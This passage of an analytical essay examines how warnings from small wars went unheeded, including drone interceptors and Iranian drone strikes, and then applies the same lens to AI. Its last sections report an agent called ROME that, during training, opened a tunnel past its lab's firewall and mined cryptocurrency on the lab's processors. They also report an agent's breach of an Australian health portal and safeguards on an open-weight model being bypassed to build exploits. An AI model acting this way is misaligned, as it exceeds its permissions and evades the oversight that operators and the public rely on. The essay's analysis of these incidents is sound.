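The success rates are less certain than the prices. Ryan writes that the interceptors could defeat about 70 per cent of incoming Shaheds by late 2024, and that the rate had passed 90 per cent by March 2026. In CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, Kateryna Bondar reports that Ukrainian officials put the success rate above 60 per cent. Ryan's first figure is a share of the attacking drones and Bondar's seems to be a share of interceptor flights, so they may measure different things. Ryan's later figure may cover all of Ukraine's defences rather than the interceptors alone, since Farzin Nadimi, in the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Drone Strategy (Part 1)*, gives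 a rate of about 90 per cent for all of them in the spring of 2026.

The economic argument holds even on the worst of these numbers. If a $5,000 interceptor succeeds 60 per cent of the time, Ukraine spends about $8,300 for each Shahed it destroys, less than a quarter of what the drone cost Russia.

Ryan dates the first large-scale use of interceptors to late 2024 and the first reported Pentagon inquiry about buying them to March 2026. He calls this a gap of more than 18 months, but his dates give 15 to 17. The gap may be shorter still, because C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) places the interceptors' rapid development in 2025, when Ukraine built 100,000 of them. If that is right, American buyers could have watched interceptors working in large numbers for perhaps a year before they needed them.

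### The offer of August 2025

American forces had faced Iranian drones themselves. Early in 2024 one got past the defences around Al Tanf, an American outpost in Syria, and killed three people in a barracks at Tower 22, just over the border in Jordan. FPRI's *Lessons Learned from the American Defense of Israel* (2025) adds that American pilots had shot down Iranian drones in the area in earlier years, in one-off engagements they had not trained for.

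On 18 August 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, offered Donald Trump the interceptors at a closed meeting in the White House. Axios' *U.S. dismissed Ukraine deal for anti-Iran drone tech last year* (2026) describes the Ukrainians' slides, one of which had a map of the Middle East and a warning that Iran was improving the Shahed. The Ukrainians proposed "drone combat hubs" in Turkey, Jordan and the Gulf states, with radars as well as interceptors, to protect American bases. They lacked the money to use more than half of their production capacity and wanted the United States to pay for the rest and take a share of the output. According to a Ukrainian official, Trump told his staff to work on it and they did nothing.

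The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. By Nadimi's figures, Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones before the ceasefire of 7 April, and about nine in ten did not get through. The few hundred that did were enough, alongside Iran's missiles, to disrupt the oil industry and help halt commercial shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Axios linked Shaheds to the deaths of seven American service members. Washington formally asked Ukraine for help on 5 March, six and a half months after turning down its offer. One American official told Axios of that refusal that if the United States had made a tactical error before the war, "this was it".

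That account relies on unnamed officials, and the White House rejected it, citing a 90 per cent fall in Iranian attacks. American reluctance and Ukraine's ban on weapons exports were both obstacles. *The U.S. and Gulf states have made repeated requests* (Kullab and Arhirova, 2026) reports that Ukraine imposed the ban after the Russian invasion, so a Gulf defence ministry could not simply order interceptors. Zelensky could presumably have made an exception for his proposed deal, but a smaller customer did not have that option.

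### A radar aircraft on a taxiway

On 27 March Iran attacked Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The Associated Press's *U.S. troops wounded, planes damaged in Iranian strike on Saudi air base* (2026) reported that a missile and drones had wounded several Americans and damaged refuelling aircraft. Photographs that appeared that weekend showed an E-3 Sentry with its tail broken off and its radar dome on the ground, and CNN matched them to the base.

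The E-3 is a converted airliner that monitors airspace by radar and directs fighters. The US Air Force had only 17 at the start of the year. The E-3 is also one of the best ways to detect approaching drones. In Lendon, Yee and Bordeaux's *Destruction of vital US radar aircraft*, Peter Layton, a former Australian air force officer, says an E-3 might spot a Shahed launched 200 miles away about 85 minutes before a ground radar could.

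Ryan opens his study with this loss. He compares it with a 2023 attack on a similar Russian aircraft, an A-50, at a base in Belarus, and argues that the Americans did not heed years of warning.

The comparison is weaker than it appears. A news report that Ryan cites described the A-50 as intact afterwards. The BBC attributed the claim that a Shahed hit the E-3 to Iran's Fars news agency. Iran also fired at least one missile that day, so an interceptor drone might have made no difference. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the E-3 as damaged and cites an article describing "a direct hit", but does not name the weapon.

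The air force had a much closer warning than anything in Belarus or Ukraine. By 14 March, an Iranian attack had damaged five refuelling aircraft on the ground at the same base, so nobody had to work out whether the threat applied there. Yet on 27 March the E-3 was standing on an unprotected taxiway, according to the American Legion (2026). Such an aircraft has to fly from somewhere near the fighting, so the air force can't keep it out of range altogether, but it could have parked it behind blast walls or farther back between flights.

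### Why the institutions did not move

Ryan concludes that Western armed forces lacked the "institutional willingness" to act. This explains less than the organisation theory he draws on, because it is close to saying only that they did not act.

James March, an American organisation theorist, distinguished between *exploitation*, in which an organisation refines what it already does, and *exploration*, in which it tries things that may fail. An organisation needs both, but refinement produces results sooner and more reliably, so managers judged on results keep choosing it. Each success also improves the familiar method and makes the untried one look worse by comparison. An air-defence command that has used missiles for decades can always find a worthwhile way to improve them.

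The American response to the Shahed fits this pattern. Engelsberg Ideas' *The West’s military malaise* points out that the United States copied the drone and used its version, LUCAS, against Iran. American forces already carried out long-range strikes, and LUCAS let them do so more cheaply. Cheap defence against the same drone would have required air-defence units to question whether a missile was the right weapon, and they were much slower to do that.

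Responsibility was also scattered. An American official who had seen the Ukrainian slides told Axios that "somebody decided not to buy it", but did not name anyone. Unidentified drones hovered over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia for nearly three weeks in December 2023, and officials could not establish who should investigate or who could act. The Pentagon's inspector general has since found that many bases in the United States remain unsure whether they may respond to drones overhead, Fox News reported. American law restricts what bases at home can do, so these cases do not explain what happened in Saudi Arabia. But responsibility is divided abroad too, where the army and the air force run separate control centres for air defence. Gronemeyer and colleagues think the link between the two is too slow for a mass drone attack, according to a summary of their paper in Air University's *Epic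 Fury*.

Australian soldiers have been training Ukrainian recruits in Britain, and Ryan writes that they have learned a good deal about drones from the recruits. But nobody has the job of turning what they learned into doctrine or purchases, so the knowledge goes no further.

Slow procurement, the usual explanation, was a real constraint, but senior officials could evidently loosen it when they chose. Ukrainian drone units often update their software daily and change tactics every week or two, while Western forces take years to buy equipment. Yet the same Western bureaucracies moved fast once drones were killing their own people. The day after asking Ukraine for help, the United States announced that it would deploy Merops, an interceptor drone system of its own. In March and April, a Ukrainian manufacturer signed production deals with companies in New Hampshire and Croatia, according to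 Defense News' *NATO nations size up an interceptor drone bazaar* (2026). By October, the US Army had opened a $4.15 billion marketplace in which ten companies offer defences against cheap drones, according to Udinmwen's *Cheap drones caused costly damage during the Iran war* (2026).

Some people in the Trump administration also took the offer less seriously because it came from Zelensky, whom they saw as a self-promoter. One official recalled thinking that the presentation was just "Zelensky being Zelensky". Ukraine wanted money for its factories, so the administration had reason to discount its warnings. The sensible remedy would have been to send a few officers to Ukraine to watch the interceptors at work. In November 2025 another official told Axios that military personnel had been wanting to do that.

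### Warning without a decision

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, gave the classic account of why warnings go unanswered in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) and *Surprise Attack* (1982). He found that the victims of surprise attacks, such as the Soviet Union in 1941 and Israel in 1973, usually had some warning. He argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the analysis made the crucial mistake most often, the analysts occasionally, and the people who collected the information seldom.

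Betts thought these leaders had understandable reasons to wait. Warning normally arrives in pieces, each of which has an innocent explanation. Mobilising an army costs money, disrupts the economy and may provoke the attack the leader fears. Waiting for better evidence therefore seems reasonable at every stage, but that evidence may come too late to use. Betts concluded that better analysis would help less than reformers hoped, and that planners should build defences able to withstand an attack that leaders had failed to prepare for.

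Betts wrote about warnings that a particular enemy would soon attack. A warning about a capability is even easier to put off because it gives no date. When the Ukrainians showed their slides in August 2025, nobody could have told the White House that it had 194 days left, and waiting another month would have seemed harmless.

His division between analysts and leaders can be too simple. Analysts who write vaguely can blame the reader, and a leader who gets dozens of warnings a week has to ignore most of them. In the Ukrainian case, though, the message specified the weapon, the region and a remedy.

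### The case for waiting

Armed forces had better reasons than inertia for not copying Ukraine, one of which is that lessons from one war are hard to apply in another. Ryan concedes this and describes a paradox in the literature on military learning, in which specific lessons are hard to apply elsewhere and lessons general enough to apply everywhere are often banal. The Gulf's air defence problem differs from Ukraine's. Nadimi notes that the Gulf's critical sites lie only 100 to 300 kilometres from Iran's launch sites. Such a short flight leaves less time to detect a target and launch an interceptor drone.

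Bondar stresses that Ukraine's interceptors depend on trained crews, sensor networks and software that assigns targets, all of which take time to build. If the United States had ordered interceptors in August 2025, it might have had the drones by February but few people able to use them. This objection is weaker against Ukraine's actual offer, which included the radars and the expertise. Ukrainian technology was also helping to defend American bases during the war, according to CBS News' *Ukraine ready to sign landmark drone defense deal with U.S., sources say*.

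Early purchases can also become obsolete. The American strategist Joseph Collins warned after the 1991 Gulf War that technological lessons from a single war tend to have "a very short life". Both sides in Ukraine constantly change their front-line drones, and the drone makers interviewed for the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* send technicians to the front to keep up. Iran has changed its drones too. Wreckage that the Emirates displayed in March 2026 included the jet-powered Shahed-238, which is much faster than the propeller-driven drones that Ukraine's cheap interceptors were designed to catch. A ministry that had stockpiled 2024 interceptors might have found some of them too slow.

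Ukraine's ambassador to Australia, Vasyl Myroshnychenko, used the same fact to argue the opposite. He told a defence exhibition in 2025 that technology that was state of the art three years earlier was now obsolete, and that Ukraine's allies did not know this because they had not tested their equipment against current countermeasures. On this view, rapid change is a reason to buy a small number every few months, since a force that keeps testing finds out when its weapons stop working. This seems right to me only for forces with a plausible need.

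 A country far from any likely attacker can reasonably wait longer than one with aircraft parked within range of Iran.

The existing defences also stopped about 90 per cent of Iran's drones, roughly the rate that Ukraine achieved against Russia, so interceptor drones would mainly have saved missiles. That saving would still have been large. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the United States and its allies used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in the first three days. A defender that uses Patriots against Shaheds also has fewer left for ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot stop.

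These arguments justify caution about buying a particular interceptor, but not leaving valuable equipment in the open, because shelters, camouflage and frequent moves work against drones and missiles of any model, including later ones. Knights and Hiney recommended camouflage, concealment and unpredictable moves to the Saudis in 2019. Nadimi recommended hardening, camouflage and concealment to American and allied forces in 2026. In September 2026, more than five months after Iran hit the E-3, an Iranian strike on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan lightly damaged eight American F-15s and severely damaged an A-10 attack aircraft.

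## Hindsight, false alarms and where to set the alarm

People still read Conflict Armament Research's 2017 findings on the Qasef-1 because drones hit Abqaiq two and a half years later. If nothing had followed, the report would be one of hundreds of accounts of improvised weapons that nobody has a reason to reopen. The same is true of Lieutenant Miles's reports from the Balkans and of the TB2's first months in Libya. Historians and analysts picked these cases after they knew the outcomes, and anyone who picks cases that way will find warnings.

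A sceptic can fairly object that this proves very little. Knowing the outcome makes old evidence look clearer than it was. It also leads people to overlook weapons that appeared in a small war, drew a few excited articles and came to nothing. Without counting those, nobody can tell how often a demonstration deserves a response.

### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic account of why evidence looks clearer afterwards. In 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages, yet the attack on Hawaii surprised Washington. Wohlstetter called evidence that points to a particular danger a *signal*, and the irrelevant, mistaken or contradictory material around it *noise*. Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu where warships lay in Pearl Harbor, which now looks like an obvious signal. But Tokyo was also asking about ships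 in other ports, and most American officials expected the war to begin in South-East Asia. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations". The Los Angeles Times obituary *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* quotes Wohlstetter's estimate that there was "as much noise as there were significant sounds".

Much of the noise in the wars since 2006 has come from weapons that never became important. Russia's military said it had tested nearly 200 types of weapon in Syria, according to *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018). An analyst had to pick out the one that would matter, while every manufacturer had a reason to praise its own product.

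### The Gurkha experiment

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Twenty students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent. Another twenty read the same text with an added sentence saying that the British had won, and put it at 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff gave other groups false endings, and each group rated its own ending as more likely than the uninformed students had. He ran 24 such comparisons with four different stories, and in every one the students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely.

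The ending students were given also changed which facts they thought important. The account said that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". In a parallel run, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of that sentence at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, a reader who opens the Qasef-1 report today knows what happened next, and so goes straight to the passages about Saudi air defences.

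The 23-point jump for the British victory was the largest of the 24, which averaged 10.8 points. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Since psychologists have found hindsight bias in hundreds of other studies, the effect is probably real, but the Gurkha figures overstate its usual size.

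Hindsight bias persists even when people try to set it aside. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known. So the best evidence of what people could have foreseen is what somebody wrote down beforehand. Two examples are Garibov's May 2016 forecast about Azerbaijan's drones and Kofman and Nersisyan's doubt, in October 2020, that Azerbaijan would soon break through.

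### Ten demonstrations

Finding out how often demonstrations matter requires a list that includes those that did not. The table below covers ten capabilities that first drew notice in small wars between 2006 and 2022. A capability counts as having mattered if it or another weapon of its class later did serious harm to a well-armed state. Lead time runs from the first use.

| Capability | First use | First public record | Later mattered against a strong force? | Lead time |
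|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile fired by an armed group (Hezbollah) | Lebanon, July 2006 | July 2006 | Yes, at once, against Israel's navy | None for Israel |
| Harop loitering munition | Nagorno-Karabakh, April 2016 | April 2016 | Yes: Russia's similar Lancet in Ukraine, 2022 | About 6 years |
| Qasef-1 one-way attack drone | Yemen, by October 2016 | March 2017 | Yes: drones hit Abqaiq, September 2019 | At least 2 years 11 months |
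| Booby-trapped drone (Islamic State) | Iraq, October 2016 | October 2016 | No clear case | – |
| Car bombs guided from a drone (Islamic State) | Mosul, 2016–17 | By February 2017 | No clear case | – |
| Quadcopter that drops grenades (Islamic State) | Iraq, by January 2017 | January 2017 | Yes: Ukraine against Russia, 2022 | About 5 years |
| Remote-controlled explosive boat (Houthis) | Red Sea, January 2017 | February 2017 | Yes: Ukraine against Russia's fleet, October 2022 | 5 years 9 months |
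| Uran-9 armed ground robot | Syria, by spring 2018 | Spring 2018 | No | – |
| TB2 armed drone | Libya, May 2019 | By December 2019 | Yes, for some weeks: Ukraine, early 2022 | 2 years 9 months |
| Kargu-2 attacking without an operator | Libya, spring 2020 (unconfirmed) | March 2021 | No clear case | – |

Even the start dates are debatable. Ukrainian volunteers had armed commercial drones before Islamic State did, and Turkey had flown the TB2 against Kurdish fighters before it reached Libya.

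The Hezbollah missile that hit the Israeli warship Hanit off Beirut was a Chinese-designed type that navies already knew, but no armed group had fired one before. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), Israeli intelligence had not detected the delivery of the missiles, and the captain had apparently switched off some of the ship's automatic defences because so many Israeli aircraft were overhead. The Israeli military's own inquiry, which Greenberg describes in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, found that intelligence had ignored an officer's warnings. Other navies had ten years to adapt before the Houthis hit the Swift, a transport ship working for the Emirates off Yemen, with a missile of the same kind.

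The explosive boat is the best example of a correct advance warning. On 30 January 2017 one struck the Saudi frigate Al-Madinah. The Saudi-led coalition blamed a suicide crew, and the Houthis claimed a missile strike. Within three weeks Vice Admiral Kevin Donegan, who commanded American naval forces in the region, explained in Defense News' *US admiral fears Yemen civil war widening into the Red Sea* that nobody had been aboard. He feared that the Houthis would use the weapon against merchant ships, when about 64 vessels a day passed through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. That December Conflict Armament Research's *Anatomy of a ‘Drone Boat’* (2017) described a captured boat in detail, down to its switches. It was a ten-metre patrol boat that the Emirates had given to Yemen's navy, and the Houthis had fitted it with the warhead of a Soviet anti-ship missile.

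Ukraine sent boats of its own design against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in October 2022. On 4 January 2024 the Houthis launched one of their own into the Red Sea shipping lanes, hours after the United States and its partners had issued what they called a final warning, as Copp reported in *America gave the Houthis a ‘final warning’ in the Red Sea* (2024). Donegan had been right about both the weapon and the target almost seven years earlier.

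An analyst drawing up this table at the end of 2017 would have put Islamic State's quadcopters among the failures. In October 2016 the group killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden inside a drone. By the spring of 2017 it was bombing from the air between 60 and more than 100 times a month, and an American general recalled a day with 70 drones in the sky over the Iraqi advance. That September, observers reported only seven sightings. These figures come from Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, a study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Rassler still expected other groups to copy the method, with more drones at a time and eventually with land and sea drones. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, describes cheap quadcopters everywhere over the front in Ukraine, although she found them more useful for spotting than for bombing.

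The Uran-9, a robot the size of a small tank, performed badly in Syria. Its makers had promised that operators could control it from three kilometres away, but among Syria's low buildings the range was only 300 to 500 metres. Operators lost contact with it 19 times, twice for as long as an hour and a half, and it could fire its cannon only when standing still. According to Bendett, a Russian defence ministry researcher concluded that such machines would not fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. In *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict*, published in February 2022, Edmonds and Bendett expected Russia to use many of the unmanned systems it had tried in Syria. However, Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, found no verified combat use of the Uran-9 in Ukraine.

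Ground robots as a class have done much better, though mostly in jobs other than fighting. Ukraine's carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, and much of that work was hauling supplies, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the government outlet UNITED24 Media. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone units had hit over 3,000 Russian ground robots that year by mid-September. When Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without soldiers, Russian drones defeated them, as Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. After eight years, the Russian researcher's forecast has held up, though it runs until 2033.

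Six of the ten capabilities in the table mattered. Counting only the weapons themselves, rather than their classes, would remove the Harop and the Qasef-1 and leave four. Counting supply robots as successors of the Uran-9 would make seven. None of these shares is an estimate of how often demonstrations matter in general, because the sample is tiny and hand-picked, and three of the rows describe one group in one country within a few months. The sample also still favours successes, because few people study weapons that disappeared. Adding the rest of Russia's 200 weapons from Syria, and assuming none of them mattered, would cut the share from 60 per cent to about 3. That is too pessimistic, since some of the 200 surely did matter, but it shows how much the answer depends on who compiled the list.

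The lead times are a little more informative. Public descriptions of nearly all these weapons appeared within months, and several years usually passed before the weapon hurt a strong force. But only the weapons that eventually did so have a lead time, and some of the others may get one later.

### What one more sign is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 per cent of the capabilities shown in small wars come to matter. Suppose also that analysts have agreed on an indicator, which is successful use of the capability by a second, independent force. They see it for 70 per cent of the capabilities that will matter and 20 per cent of the rest.

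Out of 100 capabilities, ten will matter, and seven of those show the sign. Of the 90 that will not matter, 18 also show it. If an analyst sees the sign, the chance that the capability will matter rises from 10 per cent to 28 per cent (seven out of 25). If the analyst looks for the sign and does not find it, the chance falls to 4 per cent (three out of 75).

This is *Bayes' rule*, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. The calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 9. The sign is 3.5 times as common among capabilities that matter as among those that don't (70 divided by 20), so the new odds are 3.5 to 9, which again gives a probability of 28 per cent. The 3.5 serves the same purpose as the scores that Ramsey and Boerner's judges gave to Soviet indicators.

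The result depends mostly on the starting figure. An analyst who begins at 3 per cent reaches only 10 per cent after seeing the sign, while one who begins at 60 per cent reaches 84. Two careful people can see the same second use of a weapon, do the arithmetic correctly, and still disagree completely about what to do.

The requirement that demonstrations be independent is also harder to meet than it sounds. OODA Loop, a security news digest, noted at the time that Iraqi forces in Mosul had copied Islamic State and begun dropping grenades from their own drones. They were a second force, but they were fighting in the same city against an enemy without air defences, so their success showed little more than that the technique was easy to copy. Azerbaijan used the TB2 17 months before Ukraine did, but Turkey had helped in both Libya and Karabakh, so those two cases were not fully independent. An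 analyst who counts one piece of evidence twice, perhaps because two reports rest on the same witness, would raise an estimate of 28 per cent to 58 per cent.

The indicator would have failed altogether for the explosive boats. Ukraine was apparently the first other force to use them successfully, and by then the boats were already hitting a major navy.

### When to raise the alarm

The alert threshold follows from two quantities. Let B be the net benefit of acting in time when the danger is real, meaning the harm avoided minus the cost of the response. Let C be the cost of a false alarm. If the probability that the danger is real is p, raising the alarm brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The alarm is worth raising when the gain is larger:

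p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C)

If B is ten times C, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, which is lower than people often expect. At that probability, ten alarms in eleven will be false, but the watcher will still have been right to raise them all.

The starting probability of 10 per cent was already above that threshold, so by this rule a watcher should raise the alarm over every new weapon without looking for further signs. On the illustrative numbers, doing so for all 100 capabilities gains 100C from the ten real dangers and loses 90C to false alarms, a net gain of 10C. Waiting for the sign misses three of the real dangers but avoids 72 false alarms, for a net gain of 52C.

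Waiting helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Once the delay has used up more than 60 per cent of the benefit of acting, raising the alarm over everything at the start would have been better. A second user of the TB2 appeared with more than a year left to act, but waiting for a second user of the boats would have left no time.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a full model of this choice. In each period an analyst revises the probabilities as new intelligence arrives, projects when the crisis might reach the point of attack, and compares that date with the time each planned response needs. The analyst then either issues an alert or waits for more evidence, whichever has the lower expected cost. When they applied the model to December 1941, the probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the stakes were high enough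 that the calculation might still have given commanders something to act on. They also found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was informative, but analysts at the time had misread it, much as a watcher might ignore the drop in probability from 10 to 4 per cent when an expected sign fails to appear.

The probabilities in their Pearl Harbor example came from two people who knew about the attack, so they are open to the hindsight bias Fischhoff described. Trying to ignore a known outcome does not work very well. The model also assumes that the analyst and the decision-maker agree on what matters, which they plainly did not when Ukraine showed its slides at the White House in August 2025.

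### When people stop responding

The formula treats each alarm in isolation, but an alarm helps only if people act on it, and past false alarms affect whether they do. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes kill more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings were false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The harm was about as large as the benefit of longer notice, so forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more readily.

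Not all the evidence agrees. In surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, residents thought tornado warnings more accurate than they were, and their view did not depend on how many false alarms their county had had. Death counts are better evidence than survey answers. A defence ministry probably differs from the people in both kinds of study, because it hears from the same few analysts year after year and can record how often they are right.

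Suppose only a quarter of the people who receive an alarm still act on it. B falls from ten times C to two and a half times C, and the alert threshold rises from 9 to almost 29 per cent. An alarm at 28 per cent, which was clearly worth raising before, no longer is. This assumes C stays the same. If false alarms do less harm because people ignore them too, the threshold rises by less, but real warnings are still less useful.

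A watcher can avoid much of this by not treating every response as an alarm. Blum and Paté-Cornell give each type of alert its own cost and lead time, so each also has its own threshold. Sending two officers to watch a weapon in use costs almost nothing compared with buying it in bulk. If the benefit of such a visit were 100 times its cost, the visit would be worth making at any probability above 1 per cent, so a ministry could send someone to look at all 100 capabilities in the example, including the 75 that never showed the sign.

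## Where AI capabilities appear with few experts watching

A defence ministry can study a new weapon by sending officers to the war where someone is using it. With AI, observers first have to work out where to look. The AI counterpart of a peripheral war is any setting in which a system demonstrates a capability while the people who need the warning are looking elsewhere. Open-weight models from smaller developers are the obvious candidate, but demonstrations have also appeared in the middle of a technical paper, in an Australian health database, among people playing a computer game, and in weapons.

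### Models that anyone can download

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's delay from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on an index of test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

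The 93 days include the 29 that had passed since Kimi's release. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, which is a better measure of how much notice people have between seeing a closed model and being able to download its equal.

Two other organisations have made similar measurements. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*, including the cyber estimate that Barry published in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

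| Source | Ability measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, although AISI found that the cyber gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter gaps probably make open models look somewhat closer than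 they are.

The lag had practical consequences in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) entirely on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Beijing company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 with open weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this model could build complete exploits too. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

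Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and claimed that the same tricks had failed against its own safeguarded models. Independent testers confirmed the more important point, that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 each, the model turned the fixes into attacks on six Firefox releases. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer.

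The ability to build exploits appeared at a leading American laboratory and spread outwards about four months later. In the wars the spread went the other way, with the Qasef-1 appearing in Yemen and its successors later threatening richer countries. Barry's estimate of six to seven months agrees with the four-month figure if counted back from October. If it is counted back from August, GLM-5.3 was probably somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. Either way, defenders had much less time than in the wars, where the capabilities that eventually hurt a strong force mostly took three to six years to do so.

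Anthropic did use the time, which makes Mythos Preview a rare example of a demonstration that led quickly to a response. But defenders lose part of their advantage because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and Ament and colleagues found that a model can exploit the flaw before the update arrives.

Open-weight models therefore differ from a peripheral war in one respect, since experts watch them closely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, at most seven weeks after its release. It had already assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2, and judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Experts see much less of how people use these models. Anthropic can look for misuse of Claude on its own service and cut off a customer, but Zhipu cannot see what someone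 does with GLM-5.3 on rented computers. The first serious misuse of a capability may therefore involve an open model, even though a closed one had the capability first.

### Page 15 of a technical paper

In December 2025 a team linked to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, published *Let It Flow*. The paper describes a system for training AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools and running code, and introduces an agent called ROME. It is mostly about software, training methods and test scores. The passage relevant here is on page 15, in a subsection on safety data.

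Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the servers on which the agent was training. Some of it probed the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfigured system or a break-in. When the alerts kept coming back, the team compared their times with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team could see in the logs that the agent had started the steps that caused the traffic. In one episode it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall, and it had also used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no task required either.

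According to The Cryptonomist (2026), the team revised the paper in January, but it drew wide attention only in March, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, pointed out the passage on X. On 7 March, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) called the paper new. The Block published *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) the next day.

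The press took nine to fourteen weeks to notice the passage if it was in the December version, or five to nine weeks if the team added it in January. The UN's two paragraphs on the Kargu-2 went unnoticed for about eleven weeks, also because the finding was in a long document about something else. The ROME team was not hiding its finding, and ended the subsection by asking other researchers to pay sustained attention to the problem.

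The full delay is unknown because the passage does not date the incident. Databases can make the dating worse. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, carries the date of the Axios story, so anyone who calculated lead times from it would start counting at least two months late. Its explanation of why the case qualifies begins with an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. Axios had mentioned the lawsuit further down the same article, and the entry's summary is marked as AI-generated.

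The passage is better evidence than the one on the Kargu-2 because the team controlled the system, had complete logs and tested a more ordinary explanation first. But it describes the logs without reproducing them, and it omits the number of episodes, the amount mined and the source of the mining software. Knowing the source would help to distinguish an agent that devised a plan from one that ran a program it had come across. The Axios headline that the agent "freed itself" goes further than the paper, which explains the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent by trial and error with access to tools.

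ROME was not one of the most capable models of its day. It completed 57.4 per cent of the tasks on a standard software engineering test, and its makers compared it mainly with models of similar size. It is useful as a warning because the leading laboratories also train agents by trial and error with access to tools. Whether a stronger model would do the same depends on how well its developer has closed off the training environment. ROME's training environment could evidently reach the internet.

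### An Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The delay was nine to seventeen weeks, depending on the exact days. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

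Australia is a well-known country, and OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world. The breach resembles an event in a peripheral war only because experts on AI risk were looking elsewhere, mainly at tests of new models. More experts on Australia would not have helped in July, since the people who could have learned from the breach had no way of knowing about it. The breach is also a poor test of the analogy because Australia's press and government can turn a late disclosure into a national issue. A similar breach in a country without such a press and government might never become public.

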